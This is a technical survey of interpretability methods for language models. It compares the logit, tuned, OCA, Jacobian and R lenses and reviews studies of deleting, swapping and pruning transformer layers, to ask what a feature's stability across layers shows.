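A lens turns an intermediate activation into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. A researcher can then follow one token, such as "Paris", from layer to layer without matching dictionary features across layers. But the scores depend on how the lens translates each layer's coordinates into those of the output, and this translation alone can keep a token ranked first for many layers.

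### The logit lens

The simplest method, the *logit lens*, doesn't translate at all. To build it, nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, took the steps GPT-2 applies to its final activation and applied them to earlier ones:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\right)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens leaves out everything later layers would add. It can show a concept only if the stream already holds it along the direction the unembedding reads. As *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out, only the last layers have to use those directions. An earlier layer may store a concept along whatever direction suits the next computation.

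If GPT-2 rotated the whole residual stream at every layer, the logit lens would produce nonsense. nostalgebraist suggests that such rotations are discouraged by skip connections and by weight decay, a training penalty on large weights that favours many small changes over a few large ones. The lens therefore works best where vectors pass between layers largely unchanged. Its success at a layer is evidence that the layer uses the same coordinates as the output, but not that later layers use what the lens shows.

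In the 48-layer version of GPT-2, the intermediate predictions converged gradually on the model's final prediction, and the token finally ranked first was often among the leading candidates by the middle layers. But after just one layer, the residual stream already looked more like the final output than like the input. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so if the input embedding had simply persisted, the input token would probably have ranked first.

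The input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257, so it had not vanished completely. One test text used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. Early layers preserved the first "plasma" very well, but where the model had to predict the word again, the word ranked first only in the last few layers. A token can therefore be missing from the lens output at one position while the model stores the information at another.

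Other models gave different results. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that in BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the logit lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. A likely explanation is that the input embedding carries over from layer to layer. A token that stays at the top for this reason is highly stable, but it may reveal nothing about what the model has computed.

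### The tuned lens and representational drift

Belrose and colleagues also found that the logit lens systematically favours some tokens over others. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and grows as they become more different. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average prediction of the logit lens differed from the model's own by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the average predictions of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by 0.0068 bits.

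One possible cause is that later layers' updates don't average to zero, so leaving them out removes a constant that the model relies on. Another is that different layers may represent the same feature differently, which Belrose and colleagues call *representational drift*. They compared the covariance of the residual stream at different layers of Pythia 12B. After they removed two outlier dimensions that appear at layer 4 and had dominated the comparison, the similarity between layers fell smoothly with distance. There was often also a sharp change at the final layer, whose coordinates the logit lens assumes.

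The *tuned lens* corrects for both problems by learning a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The tuned lens is trained to make its prediction at an intermediate layer as close as possible to the model's final prediction. It was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next token better in all the models tested.

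Belrose and colleagues applied each layer's tuned lens to the other layers of Pythia 12B to test whether neighbouring layers use similar coordinates. Prediction loss rose modestly at nearby layers and more at distant ones. The rise was smaller for pairs of layers whose coordinates varied in similar ways (a rank correlation of −0.78). The carry-over of information from one layer to the next could produce this pattern by itself.

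Transfer between layers is still better evidence of a shared representation than the tuned lens's improvement with depth. Predictions should improve with depth in any network whose layers compute increasingly useful features, even if no intermediate layer encodes a provisional prediction of the output. In an image classifier, for instance, features for faces in later layers would predict the label better than features for edges in earlier ones. A single lens that worked equally well at every layer would be stronger evidence that the layers gradually refine one representation.

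Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the tuned lens relies on directions that matter to the model. They first searched for the direction whose removal changed the lens's output most. To remove a direction, they set the activation's component along it to its average value. They then repeated the search, requiring each new direction to be perpendicular to the earlier ones. Finally, they removed each direction from the model's own activations and measured the change in the model's output.

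At layer 18 of the 24-layer Pythia-410M, a direction's influence on the lens had a rank correlation of 0.89 with its influence on the model. No direction strongly affected the lens without also affecting the model. However, removing any of the directions changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits, so a small effect would not show that the model uses a particular feature.

Another test, on Pythia-160M, replaced the values along the ten most influential directions with values from a different text, then compared the resulting change in the lens's prediction with the change in the model's. The two changes were more similar at later layers, and at every layer they were somewhat more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

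These tests show that the lens and the model depend on many of the same directions, but not that a particular token the lens predicts corresponds to a step in the computation, because the tuned lens learns to predict the output using any information that helps.

Suppose, for example, that a model's answer $a$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and that at layer 10 the residual stream contains a cue $q$ that equals $a$ on 90% of texts. Neither the later layers nor the unembedding uses $q$. At layer 20, an attention head brings in $a$ from an earlier position. A tuned lens at layer 10 can learn to predict $a$ from $q$, and would be right 90% of the time. The lens's top prediction could then stay the same from layer 10 to the end, even though flipping $q$ would never change the model's output.

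Stability in the tuned lens can still usefully measure how soon the output becomes predictable. Belrose and colleagues define a prompt's *prediction depth* as the number of layers after which the top token stops changing. In Pythia 12B, the model's predictions tended to settle earlier in training for prompts with a lower prediction depth, with rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.66 across 11 tasks. A long run of the same top token across layers may therefore just mean that the prompt was easy.

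### Decoding through the model's own MLPs

A lens can limit such guessing by learning less and leaving more of the translation to the model. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes replacing an ablated component with the constant that damages performance least. Using zero or a value from another text deletes information but can also give later layers misleading input, so part of the damage from an ordinary ablation may come from the replacement.

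Their *optimal constant attention* (OCA) lens applies this idea to the attention layers after layer $\ell$, replacing each layer's output at the last token position with a learned constant. The MLPs still run, but no more information can arrive from other positions, so the prediction depends only on what the last position already contains. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and a 1,600-dimensional residual stream, the OCA lens has at most 76,800 learned parameters for a given layer, whereas the tuned lens's matrix alone has 2.56 million.

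In the hypothetical case, the OCA lens could not learn to turn the cue into an answer, because its constants are the same for every text. It would use the cue only if the model's own MLPs did. Li and Janson similarly say that the tuned lens could be using directions that merely predict what attention will bring in later.

In GPT-2 XL, the OCA lens's prediction loss fell below 0.01 at around layer 35, while the tuned lens's loss never did. At every layer, when Li and Janson removed directions from the residual stream, the OCA lens's output also changed more like the model's than the tuned lens's did, in both size and direction. Some of this advantage comes from the OCA lens containing much of the model itself. It is still a good tool for finding the layer by which the last position has the information it needs, but it is less suited to finding intermediate concepts because it shows only a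 prediction of the output.

### The Jacobian lens

To find concepts that the model computes but doesn't say, Anthropic researchers developed the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built it from the effects of small changes to the stream. For an activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, they compute how a small change would affect the final stream at that position and every later one. They average the results over positions and 1,000 prompts:

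$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The lens then applies $J_\ell$ before the usual final steps:

$$\text{JLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the *J-lens vector* for one token. It is the direction at layer $\ell$ that, on average, most increases the model's tendency to output that token now or later.

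The role of carry-over in this lens follows from the residual equation. At the same position, the final stream is $h_\ell$ plus later updates, so its derivative is the identity matrix $I$ plus the derivative of those updates. Skip connections don't run between positions, so any effect on a later position must come from attention. Up to a constant factor, we can therefore write

$$J_\ell = I + R_\ell,$$

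where $R_\ell$ is the average response of all the later layers. Before normalisation, the J-lens score is $W_U h_\ell + W_U R_\ell h_\ell$. The first term is what the logit lens uses and reflects copying alone, while the second reflects what later layers do.

In the earlier toy case, a layer moves the French-or-English property $y$ from the first coordinate to the second. If the unembedding reads only the second coordinate, the logit lens cannot find $y$ before that layer, but the J-lens can, because changing the first coordinate before the layer changes the second coordinate after it. The J-lens would not respond to the unused cue $q$ in the tuned-lens example, because changing $q$ does not affect the output.

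Gurnee and colleagues describe the tuned lens's objective as "correlational rather than causal" for this reason. The J-lens measures effects, but only the average effects of small changes. Suppose a direction raises a token's score by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. The direction changes the score in every context, but its average effect is zero, so the J-lens misses it. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) objects more generally that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians it averages. A high J-lens score is therefore a prediction about what a direction does in a particular prompt, and an intervention can test that prediction.

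### Finding the unspoken steps

The lenses can disagree for most of a network's depth. For example, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a prompt that required it to identify the planet Mars and then its colour. The J-lens first showed "color", then "Mars" and finally "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but produced meaningless fragments in the first 58% of the network. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the depth onward, so someone using only that lens would have seen a stable answer and missed the step that led to it.

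In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's stability had an even simpler source. Its matrix $A_\ell$ had almost no effect, and once the researchers removed the constant $b_\ell$, its predictions were nearly the same as the logit lens's. Its advantage at these layers came from $b_\ell$, which is the same for every text and so can keep common tokens near the top of the predictions at many layers regardless of the input.

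Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts that required the model to infer a concept found in neither the input nor the predicted output. The J-lens found the concept most reliably in all six, and the tuned lens did worst overall. The tuned lens found almost nothing in rhyming couplets and in passages that hinted at an unnamed idea. It is trained to predict the next token, which in both cases was a line break or a full stop. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token through most of the network, so the lens that best predicts the output may be the wrong one for studying how the model reached it.

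The interventions supported this ranking. On two-step questions, removing the J-lens vector for the unspoken concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the corresponding logit-lens or tuned-lens vector. Barez and colleagues write that the logit and tuned lenses largely lack the J-lens's usefulness for interventions. But removing those lenses' vectors did have effects in this comparison, so the difference is one of degree. Some advantage for the J-lens is unsurprising, since its vectors come from measuring effects on the output.

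In a more demanding test, Gurnee and colleagues replaced one concept with another. The model answered "8" when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. They then swapped the activation's components along the vectors for "spider" and "ant", leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, and the answer became "6". On 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

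The "spider" vector might have worked only because it partly overlaps with the vector for "8". To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers where each kind of swap worked. Swapping the intermediate concept worked earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This is good evidence that later layers use the concept to compute the answer.

A concept can have a causal role without staying at the top of the lens's ranking for long. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens ranked 21 first at around 71% of the depth. The next result, 42, ranked first about eight percentage points deeper, and the answer, 49, ranked first only in the final layers. Patching experiments confirmed that the computation depended on these results at the same depths. A search for tokens that rank first across most of the network would have missed 21 and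 42.

### Three blocks of layers

Gurnee and colleagues used CKA to compare the pattern of similarities among J-lens vectors at different layers of Sonnet 4.5. They used the results to divide the network into three blocks: roughly the first third, a middle block from about 38% to 92% of the depth, and a small block covering the final layers.

Other measurements changed at similar depths. In the first block, the J-lens's scores looked close to random and almost never predicted the next token. In the middle block, a few tokens stood out and often stayed at the top from one text position to the next. In the last block, the lens increasingly showed the token the model was about to produce.

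Each token's vector can change across the middle block because CKA ignores rotations. Every vector could turn by 90 degrees between two layers without changing the score, as long as they all turned together. The blocks also describe the lens rather than the activations from any particular text, so they don't show how long a concept persists when the model reads a sentence.

Another comparison in the same paper shows how much individual vectors turn. At the end of the network, $J_\ell$ approaches the identity matrix, so each J-lens vector approaches its token's row in the unembedding. The cosine between a J-lens vector and that row therefore measures how close the vector is to its final direction. Averaged over the vocabulary, this cosine rose from near 0 at the start of the middle block to about 0.7 at 58% of the depth. A vector that followed those averages would have turned by at least 44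 degrees within a single CKA block.

Sampling only 25 evenly spaced layers made the boundaries look sharper than they are, and some models have more gradual transitions. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that the early block may reflect a failure of the lens. The early layers might contain concepts that the model could put into words, but in a form that an average derivative can't reveal.

They therefore tested the first boundary without a lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, they replaced the country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. As they gradually changed the proportions, the activations in early layers changed gradually too. From about 38% of the depth onward, the activations stayed close to those for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This is independent evidence that processing changes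 around that depth, but not that the early layers lack usable concepts.

### Disputes about early layers and small models

The R-lens, a 2026 modification of the J-lens, gives a reason to doubt that early layers are empty. Its developers suspected that errors build up as derivatives pass back through many layers, so they simplified this calculation. For example, they treated the number that each normalisation divides by as a constant and replaced the MLPs' nonlinear responses with simple scaling. These changes apply only to the calculation of the lens, and the model runs as usual.

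In several open models, concepts appeared at much earlier layers with the R-lens than with the J-lens. When a prompt asked for the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at layer 2 with the R-lens and layer 14 with the J-lens. For a question about the athlete Michael Jordan's sport, "basketball" appeared at layers 4 and 20, respectively. These examples alone might show only that the model associates related concepts, such as sushi and Japan, not that it has begun to answer the question.

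An ablation test on 30 two-step questions provides better evidence. The developers removed the direction for the intermediate concept from the second-to-last token of each prompt and sampled eight answers before and after. In nearly all the models, removing the R-lens direction lowered accuracy more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens direction. When they removed the directions only in the first half of the layers, the exceptions were two of the smaller models.

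The test is small, and a random direction scaled to remove the same amount of the stream would be a useful control. The R-lens also had no advantage in finding concepts in the smallest models. But the results suggest that the J-lens is at least part of the reason early layers look empty. The number of blocks also depends on the lens. In Qwen-3.6-27B, the developers found four or five blocks with the J-lens and two or three with the R-lens.

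Another dispute concerns small models. An independent test on 60 prompts compared how highly the J-lens and the logit lens ranked GPT-2's own next token. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. In GPT-2 Small, fitting the J-lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made little difference.

This is weaker evidence against the J-lens than it may seem, because Gurnee and colleagues also found that the J-lens predicts the next token poorly. In addition, the logit lens works unusually well in GPT-2, and the test didn't look for unspoken intermediate concepts. But the J-lens also did worse at predicting the next few tokens. That result is harder to dismiss, because the J-lens's derivatives include effects on later positions. Results from Claude may not apply to a model as small as GPT-2.

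A lens can score well without revealing anything, as one apparent success in the same test shows. When the tester kept only the largest 1% of the entries in $J_\ell$, the J-lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But these entries largely reflected two of GPT-2's outlier dimensions, and only nine different tokens reached the top across all 60 prompts. Those tokens were generic ones such as commas, which can score well at many layers because common tokens are often a reasonable guess. Running the lens on unrelated texts would expose this, because a token that stays at the top for every input carries no information about the input.

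### Why a token stays at the top

A token can persist in a lens's output across layers because information carries over from earlier layers, because of what the lens learned to predict, or because later layers keep using the concept. Comparing lenses helps tell these explanations apart.

| What the researcher sees | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The token stays at the top of the tuned lens but not the other lenses | The lens may be predicting the output from a correlated cue or from its constant |
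| The output token stays at the top of the OCA lens | The last position already has enough information to produce it |
| The token stays at the top of both the logit lens and the J-lens | The stream holds it along its output direction, so carry-over may be enough |
| The token stays at the top of the J-lens but not the logit lens | Later layers, on average, respond to the activation in a way that favours the token |

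A vector carried over along an output direction can still affect the output if it reaches the unembedding, even if no layer in between uses it. The logit lens can't show whether those layers use it, or whether a later layer will cancel it before the unembedding, as happened to the output of the attention head that Janiak and colleagues studied.

A version of the J-lens that includes only effects on later positions would be more informative. Gurnee and colleagues describe it as isolating what an activation makes available to those positions. The identity term disappears, so a high score requires attention to move information between positions. But this version still doesn't show how many layers use a concept. If a single attention head at layer 25 reads the concept, its token could stay top-ranked from layer 10 to layer 25 because the derivative at each earlier layer includes that head's response.

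A token's presence in the J-lens doesn't settle whether the model uses it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this in Sonnet 4.5 by giving it eight short passages and several tasks, and swapping the vector for each passage's language with that of another language. When the model was asked to name a famous author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage, swapping in French changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap. The language's name appeared in the lens about equally often in both tasks, even though the swap changed the language used in only one of them.

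The same token can also have different roles at different depths. In another experiment, a sentence hinted at a concept, such as France, without naming it. The model had to name the concept in one task and something else of the same kind in the other. Across 63 items, removing the concept's J-lens vector late in the middle block, at 75% to 92% of the depth, made the model less likely to name the concept in both tasks.

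When the concept's vector was removed early in the block, at 38% to 54%, the model could still name the concept, but it said the word about five times as often when it was supposed to avoid it. An equally large change along another concept's vector increased these mistakes much less. The early vector therefore seems to help the model avoid the word, while the late one helps it say the word. Interventions at the two depths had opposite effects on whether the model said the word it was trying to avoid, even though seeing "France" at the top throughout the block could suggest a single stable feature.

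## What deleting and pruning layers shows

Probes and lenses track what the stream contains from layer to layer, but not whether each layer contributes anything. A researcher can test that by deleting layer $\ell$, which means setting

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell$$

so that the stream reaches the next layer unchanged, and then measuring how much the predictions suffer. Many trained networks tolerate this surprisingly well. That bears on the value of stability, because a feature that stays the same across a dispensable layer may not have survived much.

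### Residual networks as collections of paths

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted layers from image classifiers in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. In a 15-layer network without skip connections, deleting any single layer reduced accuracy to chance. In a residual network of 54 blocks, deleting one block made no noticeable difference, except for the few blocks that lower the image's resolution, where deletion had a modest effect.

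They explain this by expanding the residual equation. For two blocks it gives

$$h_2 = h_0 + F_0(h_0) + F_1\big(h_0 + F_0(h_0)\big).$$

Information can go through each block or around it, so a network of $n$ blocks has $2^n$ paths from input to output. Deleting a block closes half of them, whereas deleting a layer from a network without skip connections closes its only path. Veit and colleagues compare residual networks to an ensemble, a group of models whose combined answer doesn't depend heavily on any one of them. Consistent with this, the error rose smoothly as they deleted more blocks or shuffled their order. Still, deleting ten blocks raised the error from about 6% to around 20%.

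The paths that matter in training also seem to be short. Most paths pass through 19 to 35 of the 54 blocks, but the training signal shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of blocks it passes through. Nearly all of it therefore came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. Veit and colleagues also trained a network on 23 randomly chosen blocks at a time, so that training used mainly these short paths. Its error was 5.96%, no worse than the 6.10% of ordinary training.

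The ensemble comparison holds only loosely, because the blocks are nonlinear and the final state is not a sum of $2^n$ separate contributions. The deletions show that later blocks can still work when their input is slightly altered, but not that they are independent of earlier blocks.

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that the loss of language models falls in inverse proportion to their depth, and suggests that this is probably because similar layers average out one another's errors. The variance of a plain average falls in the same proportion as estimates are added. If $n$ independent estimates each have an error variance of $\sigma^2$, their mean has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$, and removing one estimate out of 48 raises that variance by only about 2%.

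Suppose twenty layers each write a noisy estimate of the same feature along the same direction. The feature is stable, and the output may depend on it heavily, but no single layer is needed. So a model's ability to work without a given layer isn't evidence against the feature being causally real either.

### Deleting and swapping layers in language models

Belrose and colleagues repeated the deletion test on a transformer and found that only the first layer was crucial. Removing any other layer barely raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error.

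Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, ran a larger study on eight models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. They deleted each layer in turn and, in a separate test, swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. Without retraining, the models kept 72% to 95% of their top-ranked predictions. The middle layers were the most robust, and swapping two of them did less damage than deleting one, which suggests that the order of some operations hardly matters.

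Deleting the first layer was catastrophic in every model. Lad and colleagues infer that it works as an extension of the embedding, converting token vectors into the coordinates the rest of the network uses. Swapping the last two layers was also catastrophic in some models, though not in GPT-2.

These figures are for one change at a time. If ten deletions each preserved 95% of predictions and their effects were independent, together they would preserve about 60%.

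From this pattern, and from other measurements at each depth, Lad and colleagues propose that language models work in four stages:

| Stage | Proposed function | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Great sensitivity to deletion and swapping; attention mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build features that depend on context | Probes for a word's meaning improve, while the logit lens still gives uncertain predictions |
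| Prediction ensembling | Turn those features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common, and predictions narrow |
| Residual sharpening | Remove obsolete features and unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them, and MLP outputs grow |

Lad and colleagues support the last stage with an experiment in which models ran a block of five layers twice. Repeating a block from the later half made the final predictions more confident. They caution that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that one layer can take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may progress differently.

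This bears most on stability in the middle of the network, where probes for whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences worked best and single layers were easiest to remove. The features that researchers can read most easily therefore pass through layers that can be removed one at a time with the least damage to the model.

A layer can matter even when the activations on either side of it are similar. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, compared ways of choosing which layers to remove from Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model. Removing layer 7, chosen using CKA, the similarity measure from earlier sections, raised perplexity by 9.6%. Removing layer 17, chosen using Garcia's method of swapping two layers' weights and measuring the change in the model's output, raised it by only 2.5%. With three layers removed, the increases were 24.3% using CKA and 10.2% using swaps.

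Even tests on the output can disagree. Garcia also copied one layer's weights over another's, which tests whether one layer can replace the other, while exchanging them tests whether their order matters. In Qwen3-8B, choosing layers to remove by exchange was several times safer than choosing them by copying. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods did about equally well. Calling two layers "redundant" therefore tells readers little unless the researcher specifies the test.

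### Pruning by similarity

Engineers delete layers to make models smaller and faster, and they often choose the layers by how little the stream turns as it passes through. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, score each layer by its *block influence*:

$$BI_\ell = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h_\ell \cdot h_{\ell+1}}{\|h_\ell\|\,\|h_{\ell+1}\|}\right]$$

Deleting the 10 lowest-scoring layers of Llama 2 13B, which has 40, lowered its MMLU score by less than three points from 55.0. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam.

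Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, look for a whole block of $n$ layers to remove. They compare the stream at the last token of each text before and after the block, using the angular distance

$$d(h_\ell, h_{\ell+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{h_\ell \cdot h_{\ell+n}}{\|h_\ell\|\,\|h_{\ell+n}\|}\right),$$

and delete the block with the smallest distance. A short round of retraining, which they call healing, then repairs the join. Llama 2 models kept most of their MMLU accuracy until 45% to 55% of the layers were gone, and then dropped abruptly to guessing. Models from the Qwen family reached that point at about 20%. The deeper layers were usually the most alike, apart from the last.

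Such scores are useful for choosing which layers to remove. In Men and colleagues' tests, removing layers with higher block influence tended to do more damage. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) also found that block influence ranked layers for removal better than a measure based on the paper's own account of how the whole stream accumulates. Even so, a low score doesn't show that a layer is idle.

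Suppose the stream has length 10 and a layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 3. By the earlier formula, the cosine between input and output is 0.958, so the block influence is about 0.04 and the angular distance about 0.09. Suppose also that the model must answer yes or no, and that "no" is ahead by 2 points before this layer. The new vector adds 3 points to "yes", which puts "yes" ahead, and the final normalisation doesn't change this because it rescales both contributions equally. Deleting the layer would therefore change the model's answer to "no", even though the layer scores close to zero on both measures.

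The score can also mislead in the opposite direction. If a layer adds a vector of length 30 along a direction that nothing reads, its block influence is 0.68. Block influence is 0 for a layer that doubles the stream without changing its direction, even though this halves the size of every later update relative to the stream.

*FoldGPT* (2024) reports cosine similarities above 0.9 between the input and output of most middle layers in the models it examined, and concludes that these layers play a minimal role in transmitting information. But a layer can add a perpendicular update 48% as long as its input and still have a cosine of 0.9.

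A single score for a layer also hides differences between its attention and its MLP. When Men and colleagues removed the last layer of Llama 2 7B, perplexity rose from 7.60 to 13.37. Removing only that layer's attention raised perplexity to 7.65, whereas removing only its MLP raised it to 12.35.

### The curse of depth

Late layers can score low simply because they are late. Because most current models normalise each layer's input, every layer's update has about the same expected length at the start of training. Suppose that the stream begins with a length of 1 and each layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 1. Before layer $k$ the stream's squared length is $k$, which gives

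$$BI_k = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{k}{k+1}}.$$

Layer 10 scores 0.047 and layer 80 scores 0.006, though both contribute equally to the final sum.

Training could correct this by giving later layers larger weights, but often doesn't do so fully. As a result, deep layers tend to do very little, which Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) named the "curse of depth". As *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) summarises the explanation, the variance of the stream grows exponentially with depth, which pushes deeper layers towards leaving the stream unchanged. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) trained models of different depths under controlled conditions and found that layers in the deeper models were less useful and more redundant.

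The position of the normalisation step seems to be responsible for much of this. *Mix-LN* (2024) compared two models of 130 million parameters that differed only in that position. With normalisation before each layer's computation, the deep layers were highly similar, and deleting most layers after the first did negligible harm. With normalisation after each addition, the early layers were similar and the deep layers were distinct. A design choice can therefore move a stretch of high similarity from one end of a network to the other, so stability over the last third of a model may reflect where the model normalises rather than whether its features are real.

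### Whether later layers build on earlier ones

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) examined what deletion does inside the network. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* they skipped each layer of Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80, while it processed school maths problems. They then measured how much each later layer's update changed:

$$\frac{\|F_\ell(h_\ell) - F_\ell(\bar h_\ell)\|}{\|F_\ell(h_\ell)\|}$$

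Here $\bar h_\ell$ is the stream after the skip. Skipping a layer in the first half had large effects on later layers, while skipping one in the second half affected them little but still mattered for the next-token prediction. When Csordás and colleagues skipped late layers only at earlier positions in the text, predictions at later positions hardly changed. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the current prediction and does not compute intermediate results for other layers to use.

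Tests that look only for reactions in later layers would therefore miss a feature that the second half writes and only the unembedding reads.

In another test, they found information that persists after the model stops using it. In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced the stream at one token with an average taken over many texts, trying each token and layer in turn. On an arithmetic question, every token mattered until about the middle of the network, and after that the replacements had little effect on the answer. In the unmodified model, the stream at those positions continues to the last layer, but whatever it still contains in the later layers, including the numbers in the question, contributes little to the answer. A probe that found those numbers at every layer would therefore overstate how long the model uses them.

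The same study complicates Gerstner and Schütze's evidence from neurons, which suggested that neurons strengthen features in the early-middle layers and erase them near the end. In Llama 3.1 70B, each layer's whole update mostly pointed with the residual stream at first, against it for the rest of the first half, and with it again in the second half. The two measurements aren't directly comparable, because a neuron's weights concern one direction and the cosine of a whole update combines thousands of directions. But in this model, at least, a feature may survive the second half because layers there tend to strengthen what is already present.

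Csordás and colleagues also found no sign that models use more layers on harder problems, whether difficulty was graded by competition level or by the number of steps in a question. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) found that the share of layers doing effective work stayed about the same across Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Training a model to write long chains of reasoning did not increase that share.

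Newer evidence limits how widely these conclusions apply. As the previous section described, Opus 4.5 computed the intermediate results of a sum one after another in the second half of its layers. Csordás and colleagues themselves found that models they trained from scratch on mathematics used more depth for later steps.

Extra layers can also help during training even if each is dispensable afterwards. *LayerRoPE* (2026) trained models of up to 512 layers and found that the standard design improved up to 256 layers and then got worse. Sun, Song and colleagues had proposed countering the curse of depth by scaling down the input to deeper layers, but this stopped helping beyond 96 layers. LayerRoPE's own method widens the residual stream instead, and its loss kept falling with depth until almost 512 layers.

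### What pruned models lose

The best-known claims of 2024, that a quarter or even half of a model's layers are nearly redundant, rested mainly on multiple-choice tests. But when Men and colleagues removed 27% of Llama 2 7B, its MMLU score fell only from 45.4 to 44.0, while its summarization score fell from 19.4 to 0.7. Gromov and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B began to lose accuracy on school maths problems as soon as they removed any layers.

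Later work found that deleting layers can severely impair long reasoning. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with limits of 512 to 8,192 reasoning tokens per problem. The intact model improved as the limit rose, and mostly still did with one layer missing. With two or three layers missing, its accuracy dropped sharply and extra reasoning didn't significantly improve it. A smaller reasoning model, s1.1-7B, lost most of the benefit of longer reasoning after a single deletion and often fell into loops, in one case repeating that 17 divides 83521 − 17 until it reached the token limit. Retraining on 10,000 worked solutions helped, but the gap to the intact model still widened as the limit rose.

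Part of the reason may be that small errors accumulate. If deleting layers lowered the reliability of each reasoning step from 99.9% to 99%, accuracy on one-step questions would barely change, but the success rate on 500-step solutions with no chance to correct mistakes would fall from 61% to less than 1%.

Accumulation can't be the whole explanation, because pruned models also fail at single steps. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, asked models for one-token answers to sums such as (7 + 5) − 6. Pruning a quarter of the layers cut average accuracy from 72.5% to 29%, and retraining on the original models' own answers restored it only to 51.1%. On school maths problems, full retraining on the same kind of task raised a pruned Llama model's accuracy from 0.9% to 51.5%, still below its original 79.3%.

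Shrestha and colleagues also deleted single layers, and some deletions impaired specific skills. Without layer 23, Qwen 2.5 7B made many more errors in matching parentheses when it wrote code. Most deletions had little effect on summaries. A researcher who tested only summaries might conclude that layer 23 did nothing and that a feature tracking open parentheses had no causal role, when the test didn't require either.

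These results show that models can often lose many layers and still pick the right answer from a short list, which is a narrower claim than broad redundancy. A full recovery may still be possible with much more training, as Shrestha and colleagues say. But one publicly released model, pruned to half its depth and retrained on about 94 billion tokens, still had large deficits in simple arithmetic.

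### From a layer to a direction

Deleting a layer tests what that layer contributes, and mostly leaves unaffected a direction that passes through it. Immediately after layer $\ell$, deletion changes the projection onto $u$ from $u \cdot h_\ell + u \cdot F_\ell(h_\ell)$ to $u \cdot h_\ell$. If the layer adds nothing along $u$, the two are equal, and the experiment has not intervened on $u$.

The 12-layer toy network from earlier illustrates this difference. Layer 5 writes along both $u$ and $v$, but only $v$ is ever read, by layer 8. Deleting layer 6 or 7 leaves both directions intact and the output correct, though only $v$ carries information the network needs. Deleting layer 8 ruins the output even though $u$ and $v$ both still hold their properties. Deleting layer 5 removes both directions at once, so the damage can't show which of them mattered.

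If a layer makes almost no difference, a feature's survival across it is also very weak evidence of use, since nearly everything survives it. Suppose 99% of causal directions and 98.5% of inert ones come through such a layer unchanged. Surviving twenty of these layers, even if they were independent trials, would raise the probability that a direction is causal only from 30% to about 32%. But a layer that is dispensable for a given task can still write a lot to the stream, so the researcher should measure its update along $u$ and not rely on the result of deleting it.

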